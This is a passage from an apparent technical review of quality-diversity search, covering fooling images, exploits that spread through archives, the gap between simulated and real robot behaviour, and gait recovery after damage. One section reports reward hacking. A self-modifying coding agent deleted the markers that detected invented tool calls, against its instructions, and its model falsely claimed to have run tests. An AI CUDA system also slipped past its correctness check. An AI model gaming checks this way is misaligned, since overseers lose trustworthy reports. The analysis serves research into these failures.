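Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the images would also fool a second network with the same design and training but different random starting weights. For ImageNet, the two networks agreed on the label for 64% of the images, but both gave at least 99% confidence for only 6%. For digits, the figures were 46% and 27%. Only 17% to 21% of the images kept their label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs. A second evaluator would therefore have exposed many of these exploits.

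A second evaluator helps less if the search can optimise against it. When the score was the average confidence of three networks with different designs, evolution still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations, and the median score was 65.2%. A designer with two evaluators may do better to keep one out of the score and use it only to check the finished archive.

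#### Retraining on the fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues then added a "fooling images" class to the training data, retrained the networks and ran the search again. On MNIST they repeated this up to a fifteenth network. The median confidence the search reached dropped to about 73% for the fourth network and 76% for the seventh, but recovered both times. By the fifteenth, a quarter of the training images were fooling images, yet the search still reached a median confidence of 99.15%.

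On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the network's median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retraining used 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as in an ordinary class, and did not prevent fooling when the fooling class was smaller. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the fooling class. It had partly learned to detect the style of pattern-generating networks, so it would have rejected many intended solutions along with the exploits.

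#### What the archive contributed

Nguyen and colleagues say that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results, and that they used MAP-Elites because it needed less computation. They did not publish the data for this comparison, so there could still be a moderate difference. But they also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the confidence in one class and uses no archive. The networks' weakness therefore did not depend on diversity pressure. MAP-Elites reduced the computation needed to collect exploits for many classes, but the experiment gives no reason to think it raised the share of images that were exploits. Nobody had to choose an image for use, so the experiment provides no evidence about the designer's choice.

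These results date from 2014, and we can't infer from them how a current classifier would fare. AlexNet's first guess was wrong for 42.6% of ordinary test photographs, and later classifiers are far more accurate. Accuracy alone may not prevent fooling, since evolved images fooled GoogLeNet, which had an error rate of 31.3%, together with two other networks. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that larger datasets with more classes would make fooling harder, and that a model able to estimate how unusual an image is could lower its confidence accordingly. Other kinds of trained evaluator still have similar weaknesses; for example, the mathematics reward model gave full marks to an introductory remark.

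### How one exploit fills many cells

An exploit can spread through an archive by inheritance. Suppose the archive has M filled cells, of which N hold variants of one exploit. MAP-Elites picks one of these variants as a parent with probability N/M. Let h be the chance that a mutated copy still works as an exploit, and w the chance that a working copy wins a cell the exploit did not already hold. The expected increase per evaluation is

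ΔN = (N/M)·h·w.

While h and w stay constant, N doubles about every 0.69·M/(h·w) evaluations. With 1,000 cells, h = 0.5 and w = 0.1, N would double roughly every 14,000 evaluations, and the exploit would grow from one cell to 512 in about 125,000. In practice, w falls as fewer cells remain for the exploit to win, but a search with 20 million evaluations still leaves plenty of time for it to spread. This spread increases exploits' share of the archive but not the number of distinct exploits.

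A fault in a shared evaluator can spread much faster, because it doesn't rely on inheritance. GenProg, for example, scored programs by how close their output was to files of correct answers, and one program deleted those files. Lehman and colleagues explain that the test code gave full marks when the files were missing, so the other programs benefited too.

GenProg is not a QD algorithm, so diversity pressure did not cause this. But the same fault would be particularly damaging in MAP-Elites. The next candidate to reach each cell would get a perfect score and take the cell. Even a correct program could not replace it later, because a tie leaves the occupant in place. If each candidate were equally likely to land in any of 1,000 cells, broken programs would take half of the cells within about 700 evaluations and 90% within about 2,300.

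A designer can prevent this by running every candidate in a fresh environment with its own copy of the test files. Every few hundred evaluations, the designer can also re-evaluate a program known to be broken. If its score rises, they can stop the search, repair the evaluator and restore the archive from a backup made before the fault.

### Archives in code search by language models

Several recent systems use language models to write and modify programs, and keep earlier versions in an archive. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software, that repeatedly rewrites its own code. The archive has no cells and keeps every version that can still edit code. The system favours parents with high scores and few offspring, but it can choose any version with less than a perfect score.

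In one experiment, the goal was to stop the agent's language model from inventing tool use. With long inputs, the model sometimes falsely wrote that it had run a test, and made up the result. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding invented calls and one for using tools in every call to the model.

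After 150 iterations, the highest-scoring version had a perfect 2.0, but it was an exploit that had taken only two modifications to reach. It had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could no longer detect invented tool use. The archive still held a useful alternative in the second-best version, which scored 1.67 and had made real progress, partly by deleting invented tool calls from the output.

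Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agent during this run. They report that exploits were more common when the agent could see it, but give no figures. The rule excluding perfect scorers may also have limited the damage, because it would have kept the exploit from becoming a parent.

They also ran their main experiments with and without an archive, on two collections of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The figures are the best success rates on subsets of the tasks.

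| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, with varied parents | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Archive, always using the best version as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always using the latest version as parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the comparison, the archive raised scores, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare the number of exploits. Some of the gain was evidently real, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run also raised the success rate on the full Polyglot collection from 14.2% to 28.9%, although it had never trained on those tasks. The marker experiment had no version without an archive, so it can't show whether keeping old versions made the exploit more or less likely.

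*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system so that it can also change its procedure for generating improvements. The paper again includes a version without an archive, to isolate the effect of searching with a population. Counting exploits in runs with and without the archive would directly test whether the archive makes them more common.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large gains in speed from its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved code for graphics processors and drew on an archive of earlier programs. Outside users then found that some of the programs were not faster. The company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. The case shows that an archive-based search can find an exploit that its developers miss, but we can't attribute the exploit to diversity without a matching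 search that kept no archive.

### Scoring Core War programs against unseen opponents

A held-out test measures solutions on cases that played no part in the search. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used one for Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model wrote and modified the warriors, and MAP-Elites sorted them by how much memory they touched and how many processes they started.

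A warrior's score depends on how long it survives and how many others are still running. In a battle of N warriors lasting T steps, the survivors split N/T points equally at each step. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the loser gets 0.5 points and the winner gets 1.5, with 0.5 from the first half and 1 from the second.

In the simplest experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran one search against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie with 96.3% of these opponents, but the average one beat or tied with only 27.9%. Most had probably adapted to weaknesses of the opponent they trained against. The training score would have misled a designer who wanted a good all-round fighter. These warriors were not cheating, but a similar gap between training and held-out scores can be a sign of exploits.

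Kumar and colleagues then evolved warriors in successive rounds, each round against the winners of earlier rounds. Over the rounds, the winners became better at beating human-written opponents they had not met, and one winner beat or tied with 84.5% of those opponents.

They also replaced the archive with a single cell, which removed the diversity pressure but left the rest of the algorithm in place. Scores in each round were significantly lower. This is close to the comparison we need, but they report only the score that the search was optimising. MAP-Elites may have produced better all-round fighters, or it may have been better at exploiting the opponents it faced during the search. Testing the single-cell winners against the same held-out warriors would help separate these explanations.

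Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, extended the experiment to four searches that exchange their winners. The searches used either copies of one language model or four different ones. Each search chose its winners by their scores against current opponents. The table shows the peak share of a separate set of human-written warriors that those winners beat or tied with. Every condition used about the same total number of language model calls.

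| Language model | Single search | Four searches, same model | Four searches, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 70.0% |

The mixed group also filled 80.6% of the cells in its combined archive, compared with 63.0% for a single search. More variety therefore accompanied slightly better held-out results, which is weak evidence against the idea that variety leads designers to choose worse solutions. But the differences are often within the spread between runs, which reached 14 percentage points, and taking the peak may favour lucky rounds. Every condition kept an archive, so the study compares sources of variety and cannot isolate the effect of having an archive. Donaghy and Rastogi did not count exploits.

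A held-out test can also miss exploits when the unseen cases share the weakness. In a university tournament for a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by requesting moves extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to fit the move, ran out of memory and crashed. New opponents that stored the board in the same way would have crashed too. A Core War program that exploited a bug in the simulator could also beat held-out opponents as easily as familiar ones.

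### Reasons to expect more exploits, or fewer

There is good reason to expect diversity pressure to find more distinct exploits, because an ordinary optimiser discards a weak exploit when it finds a stronger one, whereas MAP-Elites keeps both if they fall in different cells. The reward-model comparison fits this expectation, but random edits did at least as well as MAP-Elites, so the gain may not depend on keeping an archive.

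Diversity pressure could raise or lower the share of exploits. Unlike an ordinary optimiser, MAP-Elites doesn't give high-scoring exploits extra offspring, but an exploit that works across many cells can still displace the intended solutions in those cells. None of the experiments above measured the share of exploits with and without diversity pressure.

An archive's effect on the designer's choice depends partly on how well the search optimises. The archives in the coding-agent and Core War experiments led to higher scores. If the highest possible score belongs to an exploit, a better search is more likely to find it, so a designer who takes the top scorer may choose an exploit more often. The archive then helps only if the designer is willing to reject the top scorer and look further.

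Looking further has its own risk. Suppose a designer inspects elites from the highest score down and accepts the first that looks sound. If the top k elites are all exploits and the designer recognises each with probability d, the chance of accepting an exploit is

P = 1 − dᵏ.

With d = 0.9, this chance is 10% for one exploit, 65% for ten and over 99% for fifty. The formula assumes that the designer judges each exploit independently. If all fifty are variants of one glitch, a designer who recognises it once may be able to reject them all, which would keep the chance near 10%. So the number of distinct exploits may matter more to a careful designer than the number of cells they fill. If an ordinary optimiser returns only an exploit, the chance of accepting it is also 10%, but a designer who rejects it has no other solution to use.

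### An experiment to separate the three effects

To find out whether diversity pressure is responsible, researchers could plant several known bugs in an evaluator and compare searches that differ only in how they store solutions. The evaluator would log which bugs each candidate triggers, and a repaired copy would show how well the candidate performs without them. The researchers could then run four searches with the same starting candidates, mutations and total number of evaluations:

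1. MAP-Elites with its normal descriptor.
2. MAP-Elites that assigns each candidate to a cell at random, which keeps many solutions without sorting them by behaviour.
3. The same algorithm with a single cell, as in the Core War experiment.
4. Many short single-cell searches from different starting points, each contributing one solution, so that the number of returned solutions matches the archive.

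For each run, the researchers would count the distinct bugs that the search triggered at any point, and the share of returned solutions that rely on a bug. To measure the effect on choice, they would ask people to pick a solution from each set under the same time limit, without telling them which search had produced it. They could also have a program pick the top scorer from each set and record the result. If MAP-Elites triggered more bugs but people chose fewer exploits from its archives, a designer would have good reason to accept the extra exploits.

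The result may depend on the bugs, so the researchers should include some that work in only one part of the archive and others that work in every cell. They should also measure the archive at several points during each run, since exploits can keep displacing intended solutions as the search continues.

Comparing two methods would take a fair number of runs, because elites in the same archive are often related and so don't count as independent evidence. For example, if people choose an exploit after 60% of runs with one method and 40% with another, it takes about 97 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is practical with a fast simulator but hard with a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

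## Screening out controllers that work only in the simulator

Roboticists usually build an archive in simulation and then run its elites on a physical robot. The reality gap is the difference between a behaviour's result in the simulator and its result on the robot. A physical robot can't reproduce a bug in the simulator's physics, so real trials expose exploits that depend on one. But real trials are slow and wear out the robot. A designer with thousands of simulated controllers (the programs or settings that drive a robot's joints) can test only a few dozen, and has to predict how the rest would behave.

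### Why the best simulated gaits fail

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, compared how gaits performed in simulation and on a small four-legged robot. Two numbers determined each gait, and the score was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten searches in simulation, the winning gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres. On the robot, they averaged 411 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 425, so some transferred much better than others.

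The simulated score is the real score plus the simulator's error:

f_sim(x) = f_real(x) + e(x).

A search that maximises f_sim rewards a millimetre of simulator error as much as a millimetre of real movement. Lucky elites arise in a similar way, but here the error e(x) can be the same in every simulated trial, so repeating the trial won't reveal it. Mouret and colleagues attribute the errors on their robot mainly to the simulator's poor modelling of slipping feet and to unstable gaits, which magnified small inaccuracies. The best simulated gaits are often highly dynamic and depend on such effects, so the search tends to end where the simulator is least accurate.

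Because the gait had only two parameters, Mouret and colleagues could map scores across the whole range of gaits. They ran 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one had a single important peak. Gaits in one corner of the map scored highly in the simulator and very badly on the robot. Yet many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. Nothing in the search favoured these gaits over ones that worked only in simulation.

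### The transferability approach

Their remedy, the transferability approach, uses a few real trials to find out where the simulator is accurate. On the four-legged robot, it worked as follows.

1. Run an evolutionary search in simulation and record a short description of each behaviour: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
2. Every 20 generations, run one controller on the robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population.
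3. Measure its gap by comparing the path of the robot's centre in simulation and in reality.
4. Fit a model that predicts the gap of an untested controller from its description.
5. Select on simulated score and predicted gap as two separate objectives, so that a controller survives if no other beats it on both.
6. At the end, discard every controller whose predicted gap exceeds a chosen limit, and take the highest-scoring one that remains.

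For step 4, Mouret and colleagues used inverse distance weighting, which averages the measured gaps and gives more weight to similar behaviours. If gᵢ is the gap of tested controller i and dᵢ is the distance between its description and that of x, a common version is

predicted gap of x = Σ(gᵢ/dᵢ²) / Σ(1/dᵢ²).

The invented example below uses the walking robot from earlier sections. To keep the arithmetic short, the description is just the body's average height, and the gap is the difference between simulated and real speed.

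| Gait | Body height (cm) | Simulated speed (cm/s) | Real speed (cm/s) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 10 | 12 | 11 | 1 (measured) |
| Walk | 12 | 25 | 22 | 3 (measured) |
| Bouncing glitch | 20 | 45 | 10 | 35 (measured) |
| Trot | 13 | 34 | not tested | 3.4 (predicted) |
| Faster glitch | 18 | 50 | not tested | 30.2 (predicted) |

The faster glitch is 8, 6 and 2 centimetres from the three tested gaits, so its predicted gap is (1/64 + 3/36 + 35/4) / (1/64 + 1/36 + 1/4) ≈ 30.2. This exceeds the limit of 5, so the designer rejects the fastest simulated gait without running it on the robot and chooses the trot.

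A glitch that kept the body at 13 centimetres would have the same predicted gap as the trot and would beat it on speed. The description, like an archive's axes, therefore has to separate exploits from intended solutions. The gap also counts errors in both directions, so a gait that is slow in the simulator but fast on the robot would fail the test too.

A controller can have a small gap between simulated and real performance and still not do what the designer wanted. Sims's towers would pass the screening because they exploit the score, not errors in the simulated physics.

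Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting the real score directly is harder than predicting whether a behaviour will transfer, because the model would have to relearn the mechanics of moving bodies from a handful of trials. Recognising behaviours that won't transfer often takes only a simple rule. For example, many simulators make robots leap unrealistically when they hit the ground, and a limit on body height is enough to catch these leaps.

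In their experiment, the transferability approach used about ten real trials and found gaits that travelled further on the robot than those from any alternative they tried. The alternatives included optimising directly on the robot with 20 trials, and taking the best simulated gait and adjusting it on the robot in ten steps. Models that predicted the real score did not significantly improve on direct optimisation. However, the transferability approach did not reach the best possible distance in either simulation or reality, which was about 1,500 millimetres in both. Mouret and colleagues also call the problem simple, because it had two parameters and many good solutions. A robot with more parameters would probably need more trials.

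### Screening a repertoire of gaits

A repertoire needs many controllers that transfer. Cully and Mouret extended the approach to produce them in one search in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013). They wanted a six-legged robot to have a gait for every point it could reach in three seconds. Their algorithm, TBR-Evolution, builds on novelty search with local competition. It sorts controllers by where the robot ends up and scores them on how well its final heading lines up with a circular path to that point. It measures the gap between simulation and reality as the distance between the simulated and real endpoints.

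Every 50 generations, the algorithm picks a random controller from the population or the archive and runs it on the robot. A regression model then predicts the gap between simulation and reality for every other controller, using a record of which feet touched the ground at each moment. The algorithm uses these predictions both to select controllers and to decide which ones to store. A controller with a large predicted gap can replace its nearest neighbour in the archive only if the neighbour's predicted gap is even larger. A controller whose predicted gap is small enough can also replace its neighbour by scoring higher. These rules stop a high-scoring simulator exploit from displacing a gait that transfers, although the exploit can still enter an empty part of the archive.

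Each run took about two and a half hours and 60 real trials, and the median run produced 375 controllers. To check them, Cully and Mouret divided the reachable area into 30 parts and ran the controller with the smallest predicted gap between simulation and reality in each. Over five runs, the median gap was 13.5 centimetres. This is sizeable for gaits that travelled about 20 to 60 centimetres, though loose joints and imprecise position tracking caused some of it. Every run also included a few controllers with very large gaps, in regions where the model predicted badly.

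For comparison, they used the transferability approach to evolve one controller at a time for a single target.

| Method | Real trials per controller | Gap (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Repertoire, counting only the 30 tested controllers | 2 | 13.5 |
| Single target | 2 | 23.4 |
| Single target | 8 | 15.6 |
| Single target | 14 | 10.6 |
| Single target | 20 | 4.5 |

With five runs, none of the differences from the repertoire was significant at the 5% level. They suggest that a repertoire makes better use of a small number of trials, but that a designer who needs one accurate movement would do better to spend 20 trials on that movement alone.

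Cully and Mouret estimate that 100 to 150 controllers in a typical repertoire are usable. A median of 217 controllers per repertoire had a predicted gap below 15 centimetres, and just over half of those tested met that standard in reality. The estimate may be optimistic, because the tested controllers had the smallest predicted gaps in their areas. The researchers also didn't run an unscreened repertoire on the robot, so we can't tell how much the screening reduced the gap.

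In a separate simulation experiment with the screening turned off, most of the controllers that ended far from the start or directly to the robot's side exploited inaccuracies in the simulator to make movements impossible in reality. Real gaits rarely reach these places, so exploits face little competition there. In the screened repertoires, the outer regions again had large predicted gaps between simulation and reality, as did a few patches in the middle. A designer short of robot time could start by testing elites at the edges of the archive.

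### Varying the simulator's physics

A designer can try to keep a search from depending on the simulator's errors, instead of finding those errors with real trials. In 1997 Nick Jakobi proposed doing this by hiding badly modelled effects in an "envelope of noise". But he gave no general method for choosing what to vary or by how much, and Mouret and colleagues point out that finding suitable noise can take many experiments. Roboticists now call this kind of variation domain randomisation. It differs from re-testing under one evaluator's own noise because the designer deliberately changes the physics or starting conditions.

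In *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets*, Huber, Hélénon and colleagues (2023) tested whether robustness to such changes predicts success in reality. They used QD methods to generate movements in which a robot arm reaches for and grasps an object, then ran 7,183 of these grasps on three physical arms with 32 everyday objects. All the grasps had worked in the simulator, but only 34% worked in reality.

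The score used in the search affected the real-world success rate. Two methods that rewarded only diversity among successful grasps reached 31% and 33%, while a version of MAP-Elites that also scored stability reached 41%. The rate also varied with object size, at 44% for medium objects, 38% for small ones and 29% for large ones.

Huber and colleagues then defined four measures of robustness. Each one repeats a grasp 100 times in simulation under random changes and records the share of trials that succeed:

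robustness = successful trials / 100.

- The first shifts the object's starting position, with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, to match the measured error of the researchers' vision system.
- The second adds noise to the arm's joints, again based on measurements.
- The third varies two kinds of friction between one and four times their default values.
- The fourth makes all three changes at once.

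All four measures correlated significantly with real success, so a designer can use them to rank grasps before testing them on the robot. Huber and colleagues also used the combined measure as the score in a second MAP-Elites search, which started from the successful grasps of the first. When they ran the most robust grasp from the new archives on a Franka Research 3 arm, 84% of the attempts succeeded. The earlier rate on that arm was 44%, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the earlier one covered grasps from all three search methods and the later one covered only the most robust grasps. Choosing the most robust of the original grasps might have achieved part of the improvement.

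Computing the measure takes many simulations. Repeating each of the first search's 400,000 evaluations 100 times would have taken 40 million. The second search started from grasps that already worked, which avoided using most of those simulations on failures.

Randomisation also covers only the errors that somebody thinks to vary. Huber and colleagues identified five common reasons for failure in reality:

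- The simulator used one set of friction coefficients for an object whose surface had several textures, so the object slipped.
- It modelled collisions crudely, which let the gripper push into parts of an object to lift it.
- It got the distribution of mass wrong, so the arm could push on an object's side, lift it and catch it in the air.
- Its 3D model differed from the real object. Some grasps held a part of a padlock that did not exist.
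- The grasp worked only under the exact conditions of the simulation.

Varying friction and positions addresses the first and last of these. But a gripper that holds a part of a padlock that exists only in the simulator may succeed in all 100 trials, because the simulated padlock has that part in every trial. Evolving more robust versions of this grasp would not make it work on a real padlock.

*Speeding up 6-DoF Grasp Sampling with Quality-Diversity* (2024) used a similar measure to estimate each grasp's chance of working on a physical arm, but varied only the friction and the object's position and orientation. The researchers tested grasps on a bowl, a mug, a bottle of bleach and a power drill. When grasps failed, it was mainly because forces acted in different directions in reality than in the simulation, an error that the randomised trials had evidently not removed.

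### A second simulator or a local correction

Running elites in a second physics engine, as in the inspection procedure, takes no robot time, but it misses any mistake that both engines share. If the designer loaded the same faulty padlock model into both engines, the gripper could hold the missing part in either one.

A designer may also keep a controller that misses its target and correct it. Kim, Coninx and Doncieux (2019), in *From exploration to control*, did this for a robot arm that threw a ball or moved a joystick. The arm first tries the stored action that should reach the target. If it misses, the method uses similar actions in the simulated repertoire to estimate how a small change in each part of the movement would alter the result. It then changes the action to cancel the measured error, and the arm tries again. The correction typically takes a few trials.

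In one dimension, suppose the simulated neighbours show that each extra 0.1 metres a second of hand speed carries the ball 5 centimetres further. If the real ball falls 10 centimetres short, the method corrects the throw by adding 0.2 metres a second. This can work even if the simulator is wrong about where the ball lands, as long as it is roughly right about the effect of throwing harder.

Kim and colleagues object that screening leaves poorly transferring controllers unused, when a small correction might make some of them work. The objection is fair for ordinary simulator inaccuracies, but it doesn't apply well to exploits. If a throw works only because of a bug in the collision code, its neighbours probably use the same bug, so their results are little help in working out how to throw a real ball.

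The table compares these methods by their costs and blind spots.

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transferability approach | about 10 real trials for one gait, or 60 for a repertoire | exploits whose descriptions resemble those of gaits that transfer |
| Varied physics | about 100 simulations per candidate | errors that nobody varied |
| Second simulator | building the second model and running each candidate in it | errors that both simulators share |
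| Local correction | a few real trials per target | exploits with no working version nearby |

A designer can combine these methods, for example by varying the simulator's physics to shorten the list of elites and then running real-world trials on those that remain. None of these methods tests whether the score measures what the designer wants.

### Learning on the physical robot

Running the search on the robot would keep the simulator's errors out of the archive. In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) give three reasons why researchers had rarely tried this: QD algorithms typically need millions of evaluations, a person has to return the robot to its starting position after each one, and an untested gait can damage the robot or its surroundings.

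Their algorithm, RF-QD, addresses these problems in three ways. It trains neural networks on the robot's own movements to predict what a new controller will do, and runs most of the search on these predictions. It then selects only controllers that should keep the robot inside a safe area. If the robot leaves that area anyway, it walks back using a gait from its archive. The archive's variety makes this possible, since a robot that could only walk forwards might have no way back.

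In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023) used RF-QD to train a four-legged robot for two hours with no simulator and no human help. The robot learned gaits that took it to different points around its starting position. Smith and colleagues compared the full algorithm with versions that lacked some of its parts, training each version four times.

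| Version | Average real evaluations | How training usually ended |
|---|---|---|
| Full RF-QD | about 600 | after two hours |
| No prediction model | about 1,400 | after two hours |
| No walking back | about 100 | robot left the training area |
| Neither (plain MAP-Elites) | about 100 | robot left the training area |

The two versions that could walk back had the best archives, and their coverage and best scores were equivalent. They also did best when the robot had to use its archive to cross a maze, where the version without the prediction model did slightly better than the one with it. Smith and colleagues conclude that walking back and the prediction model are both necessary, but their results clearly support this only for walking back. The prediction model mainly helped by letting the robot reach similar results in fewer than half as many trials, which reduces wear and the risk of damage.

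A search can exploit a learned prediction model just as it can exploit a simulator. RF-QD limits the harm by adding a controller to the main archive only after the robot has run it, using the score and descriptor measured on the robot. A controller that exploits a prediction error may therefore waste a trial, but it can't keep a cell in the archive based on a predicted result. Running it could still be dangerous if the model wrongly predicted that it was safe.

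*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) extends real-world QD to unsupervised skill discovery. Its system, URSA, also learns a model of the robot's world. For each skill it practises, URSA generates imagined movements in that model and uses them to train the controller and the networks that estimate the value, cost and features of the resulting behaviour. Errors in the imagined movements can therefore affect the controller, so skills still need to be tested in real trials.

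Training on a physical robot does not fix flaws in the score. Smith and colleagues scored a gait only on how close the robot's final heading was to the correct one for the point it reached, so a gait that scraped the body along the floor could have earned full marks. Measurements can also be faulty on hardware. An external motion-capture system tracked this robot, but Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot relied on its own unreliable camera.

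## Falling back on another elite when the chosen one fails

A gait can pass every check before deployment and still fail on the robot because the simulation was inaccurate or one of the robot's legs has since broken. An archive offers thousands of other gaits, so the robot needs a way to find a good one in a few trials. Cully and colleagues designed a method for this on their six-legged robot, whose archive contained the elbow-walking gait.

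### Intelligent Trial and Error

Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, has two stages. In the first, before deployment, MAP-Elites builds the archive of about 13,000 gaits, sorted by each leg's ground contact, in a simulation of the undamaged robot. Each gait has 36 parameters that control how far and when each leg's joints move. The search took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, but the same evaluations would have taken more than six years on the robot.

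The second stage starts when the robot's speed drops by more than a set amount. The robot makes no attempt to work out what has broken, and instead repeats these steps:

1. Choose the gait with the highest predicted speed, after adding a small bonus for uncertainty.
2. Walk with that gait for five seconds and measure the distance covered.
3. Correct the predicted speed of that gait and, by smaller amounts, of similar gaits.
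4. Stop if the best speed measured so far is at least 90% of the highest speed now predicted for any gait. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The robot also stops after 20 trials, whatever the results, and keeps the fastest gait it has tried.

### How one trial changes the predictions

The correction uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty, on the assumption that similar gaits have similar results. Such models often start by predicting the same value everywhere. Cully and colleagues start from the simulated speeds and model only the difference between simulation and reality. The predicted speed of a gait x is

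μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(y − p).

Here P(x) is the simulated speed of x, y lists the real speeds of the gaits tested so far, and p lists their simulated speeds. The vector k holds the similarity of x to each tested gait, and the matrix K holds the similarities between the tested gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. Multiplying by the inverse of K prevents two trials of nearly identical gaits from counting as independent evidence.

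Similarity depends on the distance d between two gaits' descriptors, through a function called a Matérn kernel:

k(d) = (1 + √5·d/ρ + 5d²/(3ρ²)) · exp(−√5·d/ρ).

With ρ = 0.4, the value used for this robot, two gaits that differ by 25 percentage points in one leg's ground contact have a similarity of 0.75. At 50 points the similarity is 0.39, and at 100 points it is 0.06. A larger ρ spreads each correction over more of the archive, so the robot finishes sooner but may dismiss good gaits it hasn't tried. In simulation, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.8 lowered the median final speed from 0.25 to 0.22 metres a second. When ρ was below 0.25, the robot rarely finished within 20 trials.

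The invented example below shows how one trial corrects the predicted speeds of three gaits. It leaves out measurement noise and the uncertainty bonus. After that trial, the formula for a gait's predicted speed reduces to its simulated speed plus the measured error times its similarity to the gait that was tried.

| Gait | Simulated speed (m/s) | Similarity to A | Predicted speed after testing A (m/s) |
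|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.05 (measured) |
| B | 0.38 | 0.9 | 0.38 + 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.40) = 0.065 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.30 + 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.40) = 0.265 |

Gait B was almost as fast as A in simulation, but the robot now skips it and tries C. A method that tried gaits in order of simulated speed would have tested B second.

The full selection rule picks the gait with the highest value of

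μ(x) + κ·σ(x),

where σ(x) is the model's uncertainty about x and κ = 0.05. Before any trials, σ is 1 for every gait. After the trial of A, it is about 0.44 for B and 0.99 for C, which adds 0.02 to B's prediction and 0.05 to C's. The robot still picks C. Cully and colleagues kept κ low because the search in simulation had already explored which kinds of gait were promising.

The best measured speed is now 0.05, far below 90% of 0.265, so the robot continues. If C then walks at 0.25 metres a second, no prediction is higher, so the robot stops.

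### Recovery on two damaged robots

Cully and colleagues tested the physical robot in six conditions. They did 40 runs in each condition, five with each of eight separately built archives. They compared the gaits the robot found with a standard hand-designed gait that always keeps at least three feet on the ground. The table gives median speeds.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found (m/s) |
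|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the median run took 8 trials and 66 seconds. The middle 90% of runs took 3 to 16 trials and 24 to 134 seconds, so a few exceeded the two minutes stated in the paper's summary. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials. When the robot lost its middle left leg, the predictions fell across large parts of the archive, and the fast gaits that remained were mostly those that had used that leg least.

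The method also worked on a robot arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. The archive's axes were the gripper's final position, and the score favoured equal joint angles. After damage, the method scored each position by its distance from the bin instead. A designer can therefore build an archive with one score and choose from it with another.

Cully and colleagues damaged the arm in 14 ways, for example by jamming a joint at 45 degrees, and tested each case with 15 archives. In 12 of the cases, the arm got within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre in every run, taking a median of fewer than 11 trials. In the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs. The archive didn't contain the positions that would have worked in those two cases, because they were too different from the ones that worked before the damage.

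### What the archive contributed

Cully and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They tested each weakened version in 480 simulated runs, removing each of the robot's six legs in turn. Bayesian optimisation means choosing trials with a model like the one above, while policy gradient tests small changes to a gait and moves in the direction that helps. The table gives median speeds.

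| Version | After 17 trials (m/s) | After 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choices from the archive | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimisation in the archive, without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient in the archive | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian optimisation over the 36 parameters, no archive | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient over the 36 parameters, no archive | 0.02 | 0.06 |

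The archive made the largest difference. Even a robot that tried elites at random reached about four fifths of the full method's speed, while the versions without an archive found no working gait in 17 trials. Seventeen trials is a harsh limit for policy gradient, which needs 15 for a single step, but these versions were still far behind after 150. Random choice did well because the search had already filled the archive with fast gaits of nearly every kind. Random choice would do much worse in an archive where most elites were exploits.

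The choice of axes had little effect on speed. Cully and colleagues built archives with ten other hand-picked sets of axes, including energy use, body orientation and the force on each leg. After 17 trials, the median speeds were all within 17% of the speed reached with the foot-contact axes. Archives with six axes drawn at random from 63 measurements reached 0.232 metres a second, compared with 0.241 for foot contact.

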